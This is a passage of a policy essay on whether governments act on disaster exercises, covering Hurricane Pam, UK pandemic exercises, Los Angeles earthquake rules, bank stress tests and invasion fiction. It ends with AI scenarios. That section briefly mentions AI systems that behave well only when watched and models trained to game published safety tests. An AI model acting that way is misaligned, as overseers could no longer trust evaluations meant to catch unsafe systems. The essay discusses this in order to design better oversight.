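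By 6 August IEM had turned the players' notes into a 120-page draft plan. A second phase was supposed to check whether the resources in the draft existed, but it never began. FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor of New Orleans, who could have settled such questions, did not attend the exercise, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*. One FEMA planner told investigators that the three could have reached binding agreements there.

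### Six hundred buses

Organisers planned a follow-up session for September 2004 but postponed it because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for participants' travel. That was about 1 per cent of the more than $1.5 million FEMA eventually committed to the project. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying for the travel.

A former colleague recalled that FEMA's director, Michael Brown, returned from Asia after the tsunami of December 2004 "obsessed with catastrophic events" and supported more planning. But the session on transport did not take place until the last week of July 2005, and Fontenot had left the state government on 31 May. He had brought Louisiana's emergency plan into line with the federal one, but had not yet gathered the responsible agencies, as he had planned to do next, to find and fix the gaps in the Pam drafts.

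At the July session, participants calculated that they would need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall to carry people out of the flooded area after the storm. At 50 seats each, 600 buses hold 30,000 people, so moving 100,000 would take four trips. The city's emergency chief, Joseph Matthews, told the group that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. Participants judged that their planning for buses and passengers was less than 10 per cent done.

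Their timeline listed the source of the buses as "Local/State/Federal". Senator Susan Collins later asked the witnesses whose job it had been to provide them. Fontenot and Wayne Fairley of FEMA both said it was clear that the city went first, then the state, and that Washington supplied whatever was still missing. But that rule only sets the order in which governments ask each other for help, and the timeline didn't list how many buses each would provide. Fontenot added that federal officials could not hand over buses that early without an emergency declaration. The president did issue one before Katrina, but the governor's request for it had not included help with transport.

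The plan that Fontenot updated after Pam had moved responsibility for transport in the evacuation before the storm from the National Guard to the state's transportation department. The Senate committee concluded in its *Findings* that the department failed to do the job and that the state's emergency office failed to check.

On 27 August 2005 IEM hastily finished the draft transport plan and delivered it to FEMA. That morning FEMA staff prepared slides warning that Katrina would be worse than Pam. The hurricane struck two days later. City officials had told the state and federal governments about the shortage of drivers more than a month earlier, but no level of government had hired any.

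### What rescuers took from the drafts

The unfinished drafts were still useful. As Katrina approached, FEMA officials asked for copies, and the federal coordinator for Louisiana placed IEM's planners in the federal and state operations centres to remind people what they had agreed. A night manager in Washington read the plan with colleagues and found federal tasks that nobody had started.

Players at Pam had also devised a faster way to rescue people. Boat and helicopter crews would drop people on the nearest high ground and go back for more, rather than take each person all the way to a shelter. A second team would then move them to a medical site for sorting and treatment. Rescuers used this "lily-pad" method in Katrina. Officials set up two of the three medical sites that Pam's players had expected to need, and New Orleans airport served as a third. Altogether, rescuers brought out about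 60,000 people.

The method failed where it depended on buses. Crews left many people on dry ground with no food, water or onward transport, some for days. The Senate committee called the method only half successful.

Beriwal gave the exercise more credit. She cited a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 per cent of the plan to some degree, and said work begun at Pam appeared to have helped displaced children return to school. Her company had a contract to run the exercise, so she had reason to judge it favourably. But the Senate committee, which criticised nearly everyone involved, also concluded that Pam had improved the response.

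Pam's effect on evacuation is much less certain. Between 80 and 90 per cent of people left before Katrina, while IEM had projected 36 per cent, and the city ordered its first mandatory evacuation. Beriwal gave most of the credit to weather forecasters and the media. She thought the predicted deaths had also influenced officials, which is plausible, but she cited no document connecting them to the order. Katrina also passed to the east of the city, while the storm in the exercise hit it directly. The exercise predicted 60,000 deaths, and Louisiana had counted roughly 1,100 by January 2006, with more than 3,000 people still missing. For these reasons, the gap between the two death tolls doesn't measure what the exercise achieved.

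A draft plan can change how people use the resources they have, but it can't supply missing ones. The rescue crews already had boats and helicopters, so they could adopt a better method as soon as they heard of it. Buses, however, required contracts and drivers to be arranged weeks in advance.

### Winter Willow, Alice and Cygnus

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, found that the same problems recurred in Britain's exercises from 2003 to 2016. They included weaknesses in contact tracing, isolation, protective equipment and the capacity of hospitals and care homes to take more patients.

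Winter Willow, a pandemic flu exercise in early 2007, involved more than 5,000 people. It began with a tabletop exercise on 30 January, followed by a national exercise over several days in February. It showed that officials needed better arrangements for masks, antibiotics and antiviral drugs, and that plans should make clearer which decisions belonged to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For masks and antibiotics, the recommendation was to continue discussing the costs and benefits of a stockpile, which officials could do for years without buying either.

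Britain did have stockpiles by the time of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, though it isn't clear how much Winter Willow contributed to them. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official during Covid, told the inquiry in 2023 that national stocks of protective equipment had never run out but that some places had run short. Matt Hancock said it had been hard to get supplies out of the stores quickly. The division of powers also remained confused. An exercise in Wales in 2009 found that differences between English and Welsh policies were causing tension in border areas, and Hancock told the inquiry that the law on health checks at the United Kingdom's borders was still muddled when Covid arrived.

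Exercise Alice, in February 2016, dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

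The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but assigned none of them, though Wormald said that some were partly carried out. Nobody completed the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine, and the department paused related work on East Asian quarantine to reduce its workload. A briefing paper needs little more than an official with time to read, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why the South Korea paper wasn't completed. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that if it had understood the Asian response sooner, it might have started building testing systems earlier.

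In response to a real outbreak in 2015, South Korea created spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. This fits Birkland's view that real disasters move governments more than imagined ones do.

Cygnus was a three-day exercise held in October 2016 with more than 950 participants. It simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, and its report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

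At first the government responded quickly. A committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 and agreed to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home, to plan for pandemics of different kinds, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. The record of that meeting does not mention the exercise's main conclusion. In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the follow-up work, but the board's work plan omitted all three ideas the committee had agreed to pursue.

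The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. In April 2018 ministers reported that much remained to be done and set out another year of work. The committee that had ordered the work did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were incomplete.

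Officials had finished a draft bill of emergency powers and some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or revised the 2011 national flu strategy. A few officials can write a bill, but adding care capacity takes staff, money and the cooperation of many separate providers. The unrevised strategy also delayed work in Wales, which was apparently waiting for the UK government to revise it first. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 lessons when the pandemic struck, which suggests faster progress was possible.

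Hancock said he had been told about the board and "found that reassuring" because it seemed a properly resourced way to get the work done. Clarke's criticism of plans that reassure without working also applies to the board.

Acting on every lesson from the exercises would not have prepared Britain fully for Covid. Cygnus started in week seven, when flu was already widespread, so its participants never practised stopping the spread. Alice involved only 50 cases, and no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett believes the country would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on all the exercises. She is probably right about hospitals and care homes, which would have needed extra capacity in either a flu or a coronavirus pandemic.

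### Was Brexit to blame?

Several witnesses told the inquiry that pandemic work stopped because staff had to work on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. The emergency planning secretariat paused nearly everything else in January 2019, and Scotland and Northern Ireland also paused some of their work.

Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra people, whom it could move to the pandemic response. It had also learned more about supply chains and bought more medicines. These were advantages in 2020, but they don't address the criticism that care homes still had no plan for a surge.

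The dates also suggest that Yellowhammer was not the main cause. Hammond warned about resources in August 2017, and the first deadline passed in early 2018, well before the secretariat paused its other work. Hallett concluded that the board would have finished late with or without Yellowhammer. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to put other work aside, so a programme that can progress only between emergencies will rarely do so.

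The American exercise Crimson Contagion suggests that the problem extended beyond Britain. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a flu virus arrived from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. In March 2020 the *New York Times* reported on a draft of the department's findings, dated October 2019. Officials had been unsure which agency was in charge, had too little money, and could not quickly get enough masks and other supplies. The same problems soon appeared in the real pandemic.

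Other governments evidently had similar gaps. But Crimson Contagion is weak evidence that governments ignore their exercises, because the first American Covid case came about five months after the main exercise, too soon to pass a budget and build a factory. Hurricane Pam is better evidence, because officials had a year to find the buses and drivers.

### The inquiry's remedies and Exercise Pegasus

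Hallett recommended a pandemic exercise for the whole United Kingdom at least every three years, covering every stage from the first cases to multiple waves over several years. She said outside experts should challenge its design. She also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, publish a plan within six months of the exercise that sets out each step and who will take it, and keep these documents in a single archive. At least every three years, governments should also tell their legislatures what risks they face, which recommendations they have accepted or rejected, and when they will carry out the accepted ones.

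The deadlines and named owners directly address what went wrong after Alice. Publishing the exercise reports would also have helped. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed local planning.

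The government agreed to hold a national exercise and to communicate its findings. It also promised to train more than 4,000 people a year in emergency roles, according to Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned*. By June the UK Government (2025) had marked the recommendation on regular reports to legislatures as closed, although the duty to report recurs every three years. It may have meant that it had set up a system for producing the reports.

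The exercise, Pegasus, took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 (ministerial statement, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the scenario, a new enterovirus came from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage once it had spread. Starting from the emergence corrected the main limitation of Cygnus, whose players had joined in week seven. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes Pegasus as a top-tier exercise, meaning that ministers take part and the government activates its national crisis centre.

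Pegasus also included outside groups that earlier exercises had neglected. One was VODG, an association of disability organisations, whose *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) mentions that it took part. Experts who reviewed 12 earlier British exercises for the inquiry had found no mention of the specific needs of vulnerable people.

By late March 2026 the government had published a new pandemic strategy to replace the one from 2011. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports it, and that early findings from Pegasus directly informed it. The strategy came less than five months after the last day of the exercise, much faster than anything that followed Cygnus, whose lessons had included updating the 2011 strategy. The money is more likely due to Covid and the inquiry than to Pegasus. Pegasus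 may have influenced the strategy's contents, but the public can't judge how much until the government publishes the findings.

The report has taken longer than Hallett's timetable might suggest. Counting from 30 October 2025, it was due at the end of January 2026. In December the health minister Ashley Dalton told Parliament that one report would cover all phases, including a fourth on recovery, and would appear "in due course" (Dalton (2025), in *Disease Control*). In January a government whip, Baroness Anderson, said that the recovery phase would take place in the summer and the report would follow in the winter (answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament (2026)).

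On that schedule, the public would wait more than a year for the findings from the first three phases. The government can argue that the exercise ends with the recovery phase and the three months start then. But that would let a government postpone its own deadline by adding a phase to an exercise, and the action plan would also come later, probably in early 2027.

### Where lessons get lost

Six failures account for most of what happened after these exercises.

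| Failure | Case |
|---|---|
| No owner | The health department assigned none of Alice's 12 actions |
| No money | FEMA could not find $15,000 for the Pam follow-up |
| No deadline, or one that slips freely | Winter Willow led to more discussion of a stockpile; the work after Cygnus missed its date in early 2018 |
| No published follow-up | Councils did not know about Alice for more than six years |
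| Staff turnover | Fontenot left before bringing Louisiana's agencies together |
| Competing threats | Terrorism took FEMA's staff after 2001; Yellowhammer took Britain's in 2019 |

Fixing one of these problems is often not enough. Louisiana's transportation department was responsible for moving people before the storm but didn't do it. More than 300 people knew what Pam had predicted, so secrecy wasn't the obstacle there. The flu board had a deadline, but nothing happened when it passed. Lack of money can also be a sign of low priority, since a state that badly wanted the September session could have found $15,000.

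One smaller British exercise had a better result. In March 2015 NHS England tested whether four hospital centres could treat several Ebola patients at once, and found serious problems. Shortly afterwards it set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which commissioned four new treatment centres with two beds each. The programme had an organisation in charge and a limited task it could pay for. It was also a response to a real epidemic in West Africa, so the exercise was not the only reason for it. The eight beds were far fewer than a pandemic would need.

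Investigators looked closely at Pam and Cygnus because disasters followed, so these cases can't show how often each failure occurs.

### Checking an exercise after a year

Within about a year of both Pam and Cygnus, someone had noted that the work was in trouble. Hammond's warning came ten months after Cygnus, and the participants who judged the bus planning less than 10 per cent done met almost exactly a year after Pam. Alice's unassigned actions would have been just as easy to find. A yearly audit could therefore have caught all three problems, if the auditor reported to someone with the power to act.

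The auditor needs the exercise report, access to the people responsible and some independence from them. The method can be simple:

1. Choose the three to five recommendations that would matter most in a real disaster, before finding out which ones are complete.
2. Write down what success would look like in practice. "Review transport" is too vague. "Have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before landfall" can be checked.
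3. For each recommendation, find the person responsible, the budget that pays for it and the date when it is due. If the person has changed jobs, ask the successor to explain the task.
4. Look for evidence outside the responsible office, such as a signed contract or the result of a new test.
5. Record how far each recommendation has got: attention, stated position, formal decision or implementation. If officials have rejected one, record their reason, because players can be wrong about what is needed.
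6. Publish the results, apart from details that would help an attacker, and set a date for the next check.

If the important recommendations are chosen first, a department cannot improve its score by completing easy ones. Eight of Cygnus's 22 lessons (36 per cent) were complete by June 2020, but that figure gives equal weight to a shared document library and a plan for care homes.

An audit of Pam in July 2005 would have shown that the bus plan had reached only the level of attention. The plan specified a number and a time, but it had no division of responsibility, no budget and too few drivers. The rescue method would have rated higher because crews already had most of the equipment, though nobody had yet trained with the plan. The auditor could then have asked the planners how people would leave the high ground, and learned that the rescue method depended on the same missing buses.

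## Tying a scenario to a rule or a budget

An audit a year after an exercise can show that nobody acted on it. Officials can also decide beforehand what someone must do if the result is bad. American bank regulators do this by testing banks against an imagined recession. The more a bank would lose in it, the more capital the bank must hold. Los Angeles had no such rule for earthquakes, but the seismologist who led work on an earthquake scenario later joined the mayor's staff and helped write a law that covered about 15,000 buildings. British officials rehearsed a bank failure, found that the law gave them too few powers, and left the law unchanged until a bank failed.

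### The ShakeOut earthquake

*The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) described a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault. Geologists worked out how the fault might move, and seismologists and computer scientists modelled the shaking. Engineers then estimated the damage, and social scientists estimated the effects on people and the economy. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), the damage estimates drew on 13 special studies and 6 expert panels. The estimated toll was about 1,800 deaths and $213 billion in losses, and NEHRP's *A Hypothetical Disaster Comes to Life* (2008) adds 50,000 injuries. The scientists said the figures would have been higher if owners had not already strengthened many buildings, so the scenario also gave evidence for strengthening buildings.

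The scenario got attention immediately. The two geological surveys released it during a congressional hearing on 22 May 2008 (Insurance Journal, 2008), and California based its largest earthquake drill on it that November. But Los Angeles waited until October 2015 to require owners to strengthen the buildings most likely to collapse.

The law covered two types of building. Soft-story buildings are mostly wooden apartment blocks with flats above a carport or garage, where thin posts hold up the open side. Sixteen people died when one collapsed in the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Non-ductile concrete buildings have too little steel in their frames to bend safely, so they can break suddenly. Engineers knew how to strengthen both types.

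### Who got the law passed

The city had the ShakeOut report for seven years before it acted, so the report can't explain the timing. Northridge and the engineering fix were older still, so they can't explain it either. Other things had changed by 2014. In 2011, an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, brought down two concrete office towers and killed 133 people in them. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles will have the nation’s toughest earthquake safety rules* recounts that reporters then searched thousands of records and found more than 1,000 buildings in Los Angeles that appeared to be concrete. Few of those they examined more closely had been strengthened. *What California can learn about earthquake safety from Santa Monica* (2023), also in the Times, says the newspaper's 2013 investigation showed that officials had known about the danger for decades and done little.

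The city also got a new mayor, Eric Garcetti, in 2013. In January 2014 he appointed Lucy Jones, ShakeOut's first author, as his science adviser, on loan from the USGS. FMLink's *Mayor Garcetti announces earthquake plan for Los Angeles buildings* (2015) reports that she consulted businesses, property owners and others in more than 150 meetings. According to STRUCTURE magazine, she also worked on a task force with city staff and structural engineers. Their report, *Resilience by Design*, came out in December 2014 and proposed specific ordinances.

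The plan gave owners 5 years to strengthen soft-story buildings and 30 years for concrete ones, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The final law allowed 7 and 25 years. It otherwise followed two of the plan's main recommendations, which strongly links it to Jones's work at city hall. Its link to ShakeOut is weaker. The City of Los Angeles later cited the Northridge, Mexico City and Christchurch earthquakes as its reasons for passing the law. When the council voted, the Associated Press reported in *Los Angeles orders quake retrofit for many older buildings* (2015) that a massive earthquake could kill up to 18,000 people. That is ten times the number of deaths in ShakeOut, so the figure came from other research.

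ShakeOut probably contributed most by preparing Jones to advise the mayor. By 2014 she had spent years working out what a large earthquake would do to the region, and advising on that was part of her job. Another adviser might have used the same report but might not have held 150 meetings about it, and a mayor with no interest in earthquakes would not have appointed an adviser on them.

Los Angeles might have acted on soft-story buildings anyway, since San Francisco and a few other Californian cities already had rules for them. But Lincoln Daily News (2015) quotes Jones as saying that no American city had ever made owners strengthen brittle concrete buildings. Garcetti and Jones therefore probably made more difference to the city's concrete rule than to its soft-story rule.

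### How many buildings are stronger

The rule for concrete buildings has also led to less retrofit work so far. When Garcetti signed the law, the city expected it to cover about 13,500 soft-story and 1,500 concrete buildings, according to a release carried by the Van Nuys Neighborhood Council. The city later lowered both estimates.

| Type of building | Covered | Finished by 1 February 2024 | Share |
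|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-story | 12,347 | 9,377 | 76% |
| Non-ductile concrete | 1,194 | 72 | 6% |

These figures come from two reports by the city building department (LADBS), *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) and *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status* (2024). Owners of concrete buildings still have many years before their deadline, so the low share for concrete doesn't mean they have broken the law. Owners of soft-story buildings had seven years from the date of their order, and LADBS sent those orders between May 2016 and November 2017. The first deadlines had therefore passed by the time of the count, and the last fell in late 2024.

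The city's counts of strengthened buildings are unreliable. Owners complained after the Los Angeles Times published a map, based on city data, that listed their strengthened buildings as unsafe. The newspaper's *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) found that the city had wrongly combined its permit and address databases. City Hall was listed as unstrengthened, though workers had finished its seismic upgrade in 2001. During 2024 officials put the number of concrete buildings with finished retrofits at 73, then 91, then 127 and finally 101, or about 8 per cent. They stopped publishing monthly reports and promised to hire an independent auditor.

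The law has clearly been implemented, since thousands of owners have done the work. But for years the city couldn't say accurately which owners had done it, and a tenant choosing a flat needs to know whether the work has been done on that building.

### The bank test of 2009

In Los Angeles, it took a person to turn a scenario into law, but in the first American bank stress test, regulators linked the scenario directly to policy. They began the test in late February 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s, and published the results on 7 May. The regulators, who included the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), wanted to know whether the 19 largest banks could absorb their losses and keep lending if the downturn became worse than expected (Federal Reserve 2009).

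The test measured capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Ten banks had too little and needed about $75 billion more between them, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America (Wagner and Aversa, 2009, *10 big banks need to raise $75B in new capital*). Each had until 8 June to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009).

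The regulators had also arranged for the government to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from private investors, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. This made the results safer to publish, because a bank with a large shortfall would not simply collapse when depositors read about it. Nine of the ten banks met the November deadline, and the government supplied capital to the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC. By contrast, the organisers of the Hurricane Pam exercise had to postpone a session because they lacked $15,000.

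The regulators needed agreement only that a large bank should survive the worse recession, not on how likely that recession was, and they then calculated how much capital that would take. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury in 2009 and later joined the Fed's board, called the test an improvised measure to restore confidence in the banks. The crisis had given regulators the authority and the money, so the test alone doesn't explain why the banks acted so quickly.

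### From a loss to a requirement

Congress made the test annual after the crisis. Since 2020 the Fed has set each bank's capital requirement with a formula that uses the bank's test result. The rule applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank starts with a ratio of 12 per cent, which falls to 8 per cent at the worst point of the imagined recession. The fall is 4 percentage points. The Fed adds the dividends the bank plans to pay over a year, say 0.5 points, and gets a "stress capital buffer" of 4.5 per cent. Had the sum been below 2.5 per cent, the Fed would have used 2.5. It then adds the minimum of 4.5 per cent that every bank must hold:

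4.5% + (12% − 8%) + 0.5% = 9%

If the bank has $500 billion of assets after adjusting for risk, it must hold $45 billion of capital, and it holds $60 billion. The largest banks must also meet a capital surcharge.

The bank in this example passes the test easily, since 8 per cent is well above the minimum of 4.5, but the test still affects it. If it really lost 3.5 points of capital the following year, its ratio would be 8.5 per cent, below its requirement of 9. The Fed would then limit its payments to shareholders and its executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains. These limits would apply without a separate decision about whether the scenario deserved a response.

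Such a formula also means that every assumption affects how much capital banks must hold. If a slightly milder recession reduced the fall from 4 points to 3, the bank's requirement would drop by $5 billion. Banks therefore have a strong reason to argue about the scenario and the Fed's models, and to change their business to suit both.

### Banks that study for the test

Suppose the Fed's model predicts heavy losses on one type of loan and light losses on another that is just as risky. A bank that knows this can switch to the second type and lower its capital requirement without lowering its risk. This becomes easier the more the Fed publishes about its models and the less it changes them.

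Publishing the assumptions would have improved Dark Winter, since revealing an estimate of smallpox's transmission rate doesn't affect how the disease spreads, whereas banks respond to what regulators reveal. Banks still have a good argument for disclosure, because a regulator can make mistakes and a company that may have to hold billions of dollars more should be able to check the calculation. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the scenarios before the Fed used them (American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* describes the case).

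In 2025 the Fed proposed much of what they wanted. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected that the stress test could become an "ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the Fed would publish each year's draft scenarios by 15 October but test banks on the assets they held on 30 September. A bank could not then rearrange its loans to suit the scenario after seeing it. It could still study the models, which change less from year to year.

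The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 exposed a different weakness. The bank had bought large amounts of long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. Depositors noticed and withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had low or falling interest rates, as is usual in a recession. Long-term bonds hold their value or gain under those conditions, so a bank with this problem would have looked safer than it was.

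Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that it was not due to take the Fed's stress test until 2024, so the Fed's choice of scenario didn't cause its failure. A test of capital would also have revealed little about how quickly its depositors might leave. But other banks held similar bonds, and the one severe recession in the Fed's test did not reveal the risk in them. When a rule uses a single scenario, banks have a financial reason to prepare for that one and little reason to prepare for others.

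### The Fed's changes

In 2026 the Fed ran its stress test without using the results to set banks' capital buffers. In February it had frozen each bank's buffer until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). In June it reported that the 32 banks tested would lose about $708 billion in the test's scenario, and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent (FindKnowDo, *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*). This was the smallest decline since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

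Barr voted against the freeze because it left requirements at "outdated levels" (Barr, 2026). He objected partly because it broke the link between a bank's current risks and its requirement. The 2026 result was slightly better than the one for 2025, when the combined ratio fell by 1.8 points, so new buffers would have been the same or lower on average. But he also complained that changes to the models had made the test milder, so the small decline is weak evidence that banks had become safer.

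On 30 September 2026 the board adopted the main reforms by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the public will comment on scenarios and models every year and that the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese financial news report, that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much changing their overall level.

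In the example above, suppose the bank's ratio had fallen by only 2 points in the previous year's test.

| | Latest test only | Average of two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in capital ratio | 4 points | 3 points |
| Planned dividends | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Minimum for every bank | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Requirement | 9% | 8% |
| Capital needed | $45 billion | $40 billion |

Averaging prevents a needless jump in the bank's requirement if the earlier result was an accident of the model, but if the bank really has become riskier, the requirement will be $5 billion too low for a year.

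Barr would prefer to separate the test from the capital formula. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) describes his proposal to tailor capital levels more closely to each bank. Regulators could then try unfamiliar scenarios, including sudden rises in interest rates, without giving banks a reason to fight each one. But banks could ignore an alarming result unless a supervisor insisted that they act. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping one predictable test for the formula and running other scenarios beside it. The Fed did something like this in 2024, when it tested higher interest rates and a sudden rise in deposit costs in an analysis that did not affect capital requirements.

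### Britain before Northern Rock

British regulators also rehearsed a banking crisis before one happened. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised individual banks, shared responsibility for handling one. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2009 that the three had known since 2004, partly from their exercises, that their arrangements for dealing with a failing bank were inadequate. The Treasury had not treated fixing them as urgent.

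The biggest gap was in the law, which put a failing British bank through much the same insolvency process as any other company. Officials had no special power to take it over early and move its deposits to a healthy bank, so customers could lose access to their accounts while administrators handled the insolvency. The compensation scheme covered all of the first £2,000 but only 90 per cent of the next £33,000, and payment could take months. Customers who heard that their bank was in trouble therefore had good reason to withdraw everything at once.

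Northern Rock had paid for its mortgages largely by borrowing from other financial institutions, which stopped lending in the summer of 2007. When news came out in September that the bank needed emergency help from the Bank of England, customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their money. The run eased only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee their deposits. In February 2008 Parliament passed an emergency law to nationalise the bank, and a year later it created permanent powers to deal with failing banks.

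Officials already knew of a remedy in 2004, since American regulators had been closing banks and protecting their depositors for decades. The Treasury could have proposed a law, but it had no deadline for responding to the exercises, and ministers couldn't judge how much harm delay would do just from hearing that the law had gaps. No large British bank had failed recently, and a bill would have taken parliamentary time from other business. Even with new powers, Northern Rock would probably have failed because of the way it borrowed, but better protection for depositors might well have prevented the queues.

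### What AI scenarios have and lack

The bank test had a measurable result, an authority that could act on it and a remedy people already understood. Los Angeles had all three once Jones's task force turned the earthquake research into proposals. Inspectors could identify weak buildings, the council could pass a law and engineers could strengthen the buildings. The British case shows that a known remedy and a body able to adopt it are not enough if that body can put off the decision without penalty.

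AI scenarios differ widely in how many of these they have.

| AI scenario | Measurable result | Responsible authority | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Viral Uplift*: an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic | Yes, such as hospital beds and stocks of masks | Health departments | Largely, though a vaccine for a new virus takes time |
| *Robot Insurgency*: AI agents attack infrastructure | Partly, such as how long a utility can run offline | Split between agencies and private companies | Backup systems, but no proven way to remove the agents |
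| *AI 2027*: a company can't tell whether its AI shares its goals | For the speed of AI research, but not for the AI's goals | No single body | No reliable one |
| *Plan A*: the United States and China slow down together | Only with new technology for checking compliance | Both governments, acting jointly | A proposal that nobody has tried |

The bank test is easiest to copy in the second row. A regulator could tell water companies to assume that attackers had disabled their computer networks, and require each one to keep supplying clean water for three days. A company that lasted only one day in a real trial would have six months to install manual controls or backup equipment. These would be useful no matter who was behind the attack, which is what the players in *Robot Insurgency* wanted. But the regulator would need legal power to order the work and would need to know who would pay for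 it.

A similar rule for the AI system in *AI 2027* would be much harder to write. A government could require a company to stop using a system that failed a safety test, but it would first need a test that could tell a trustworthy system from one that behaved well only when watched. Some AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards if a model gets certain test results, but the company usually chooses the test and can rewrite the policy, as if a bank set its own capital requirement.

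Barr's warning applies more strongly to AI. A bank has to buy and sell loans to exploit a predictable test, but a developer can train a model on problems that resemble the published ones, even without meaning to cheat. A regulator would need to keep some tests secret and change them often, while publishing enough about the standard for companies to challenge a mistaken result.

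## Scenarios that misled officials or backfired

Tying a law or a budget to a scenario does good only if the danger in it is real. In 1909 a British government committee recommended a new secret service after hearing evidence that a novelist had collected from newspaper readers. The army of German spies it described did not exist. A sound scenario can also backfire on its authors. After Covid arrived, many people took a pandemic exercise from the previous autumn as proof that somebody had planned the outbreak. An author whose predicted disaster doesn't happen on time may also lose credibility, although the evidence on this is mixed.

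### Invasion stories

Political campaigners used British invasion stories from the start. *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), by the army officer George Chesney, describes an impoverished Britain fifty years after a German conquest. Chesney wanted readers to join the Volunteers, a part-time reserve force, but recruitment remained disastrous, according to *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025). In Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two amateur yachtsmen discover German preparations for an attack. Childers added a postscript welcoming a new defence committee and more warships, as if his story had brought them about, but the government had begun work on both before the book was published.

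William Le Queux had a larger audience. On 14 March 1906 the *Daily Mail*, then the most successful newspaper in the world, began printing his *The Invasion of 1910*. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, a national hero who wanted compulsory military service, helped to plan it. The two men spent four months touring southern and eastern England to work out where a German army might go. The paper's owner, Alfred Harmsworth, then changed the invasion route to pass through larger towns, because villages would not sell enough newspapers. Men dressed as German soldiers paraded through London to advertise the story, which added 80,000 to the paper's circulation.

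One of the campaign's two claims was that Germany could invade by surprise. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, had already concluded in 1905 that an invasion large enough to threaten Britain's independence was impossible. The government reopened the question in 1907, after the press campaign, and Roberts gave evidence. In October 1908 the new inquiry again rejected the possibility of a surprise attack. Its members could compare the claim with what the navy knew about ships and ports.

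The other claim was that Britain was already full of German spies, who would wreck the railways before the army landed. Nobody in government could check this.

### The evidence shown to the 1909 committee

In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), Le Queux claimed that Britain had more than 5,000 German agents. The *Weekly News*, which was about to serialise the book, offered readers a £10 prize for their own encounters with spies. It suggested readers might have seen the charts and plans that spies were preparing.

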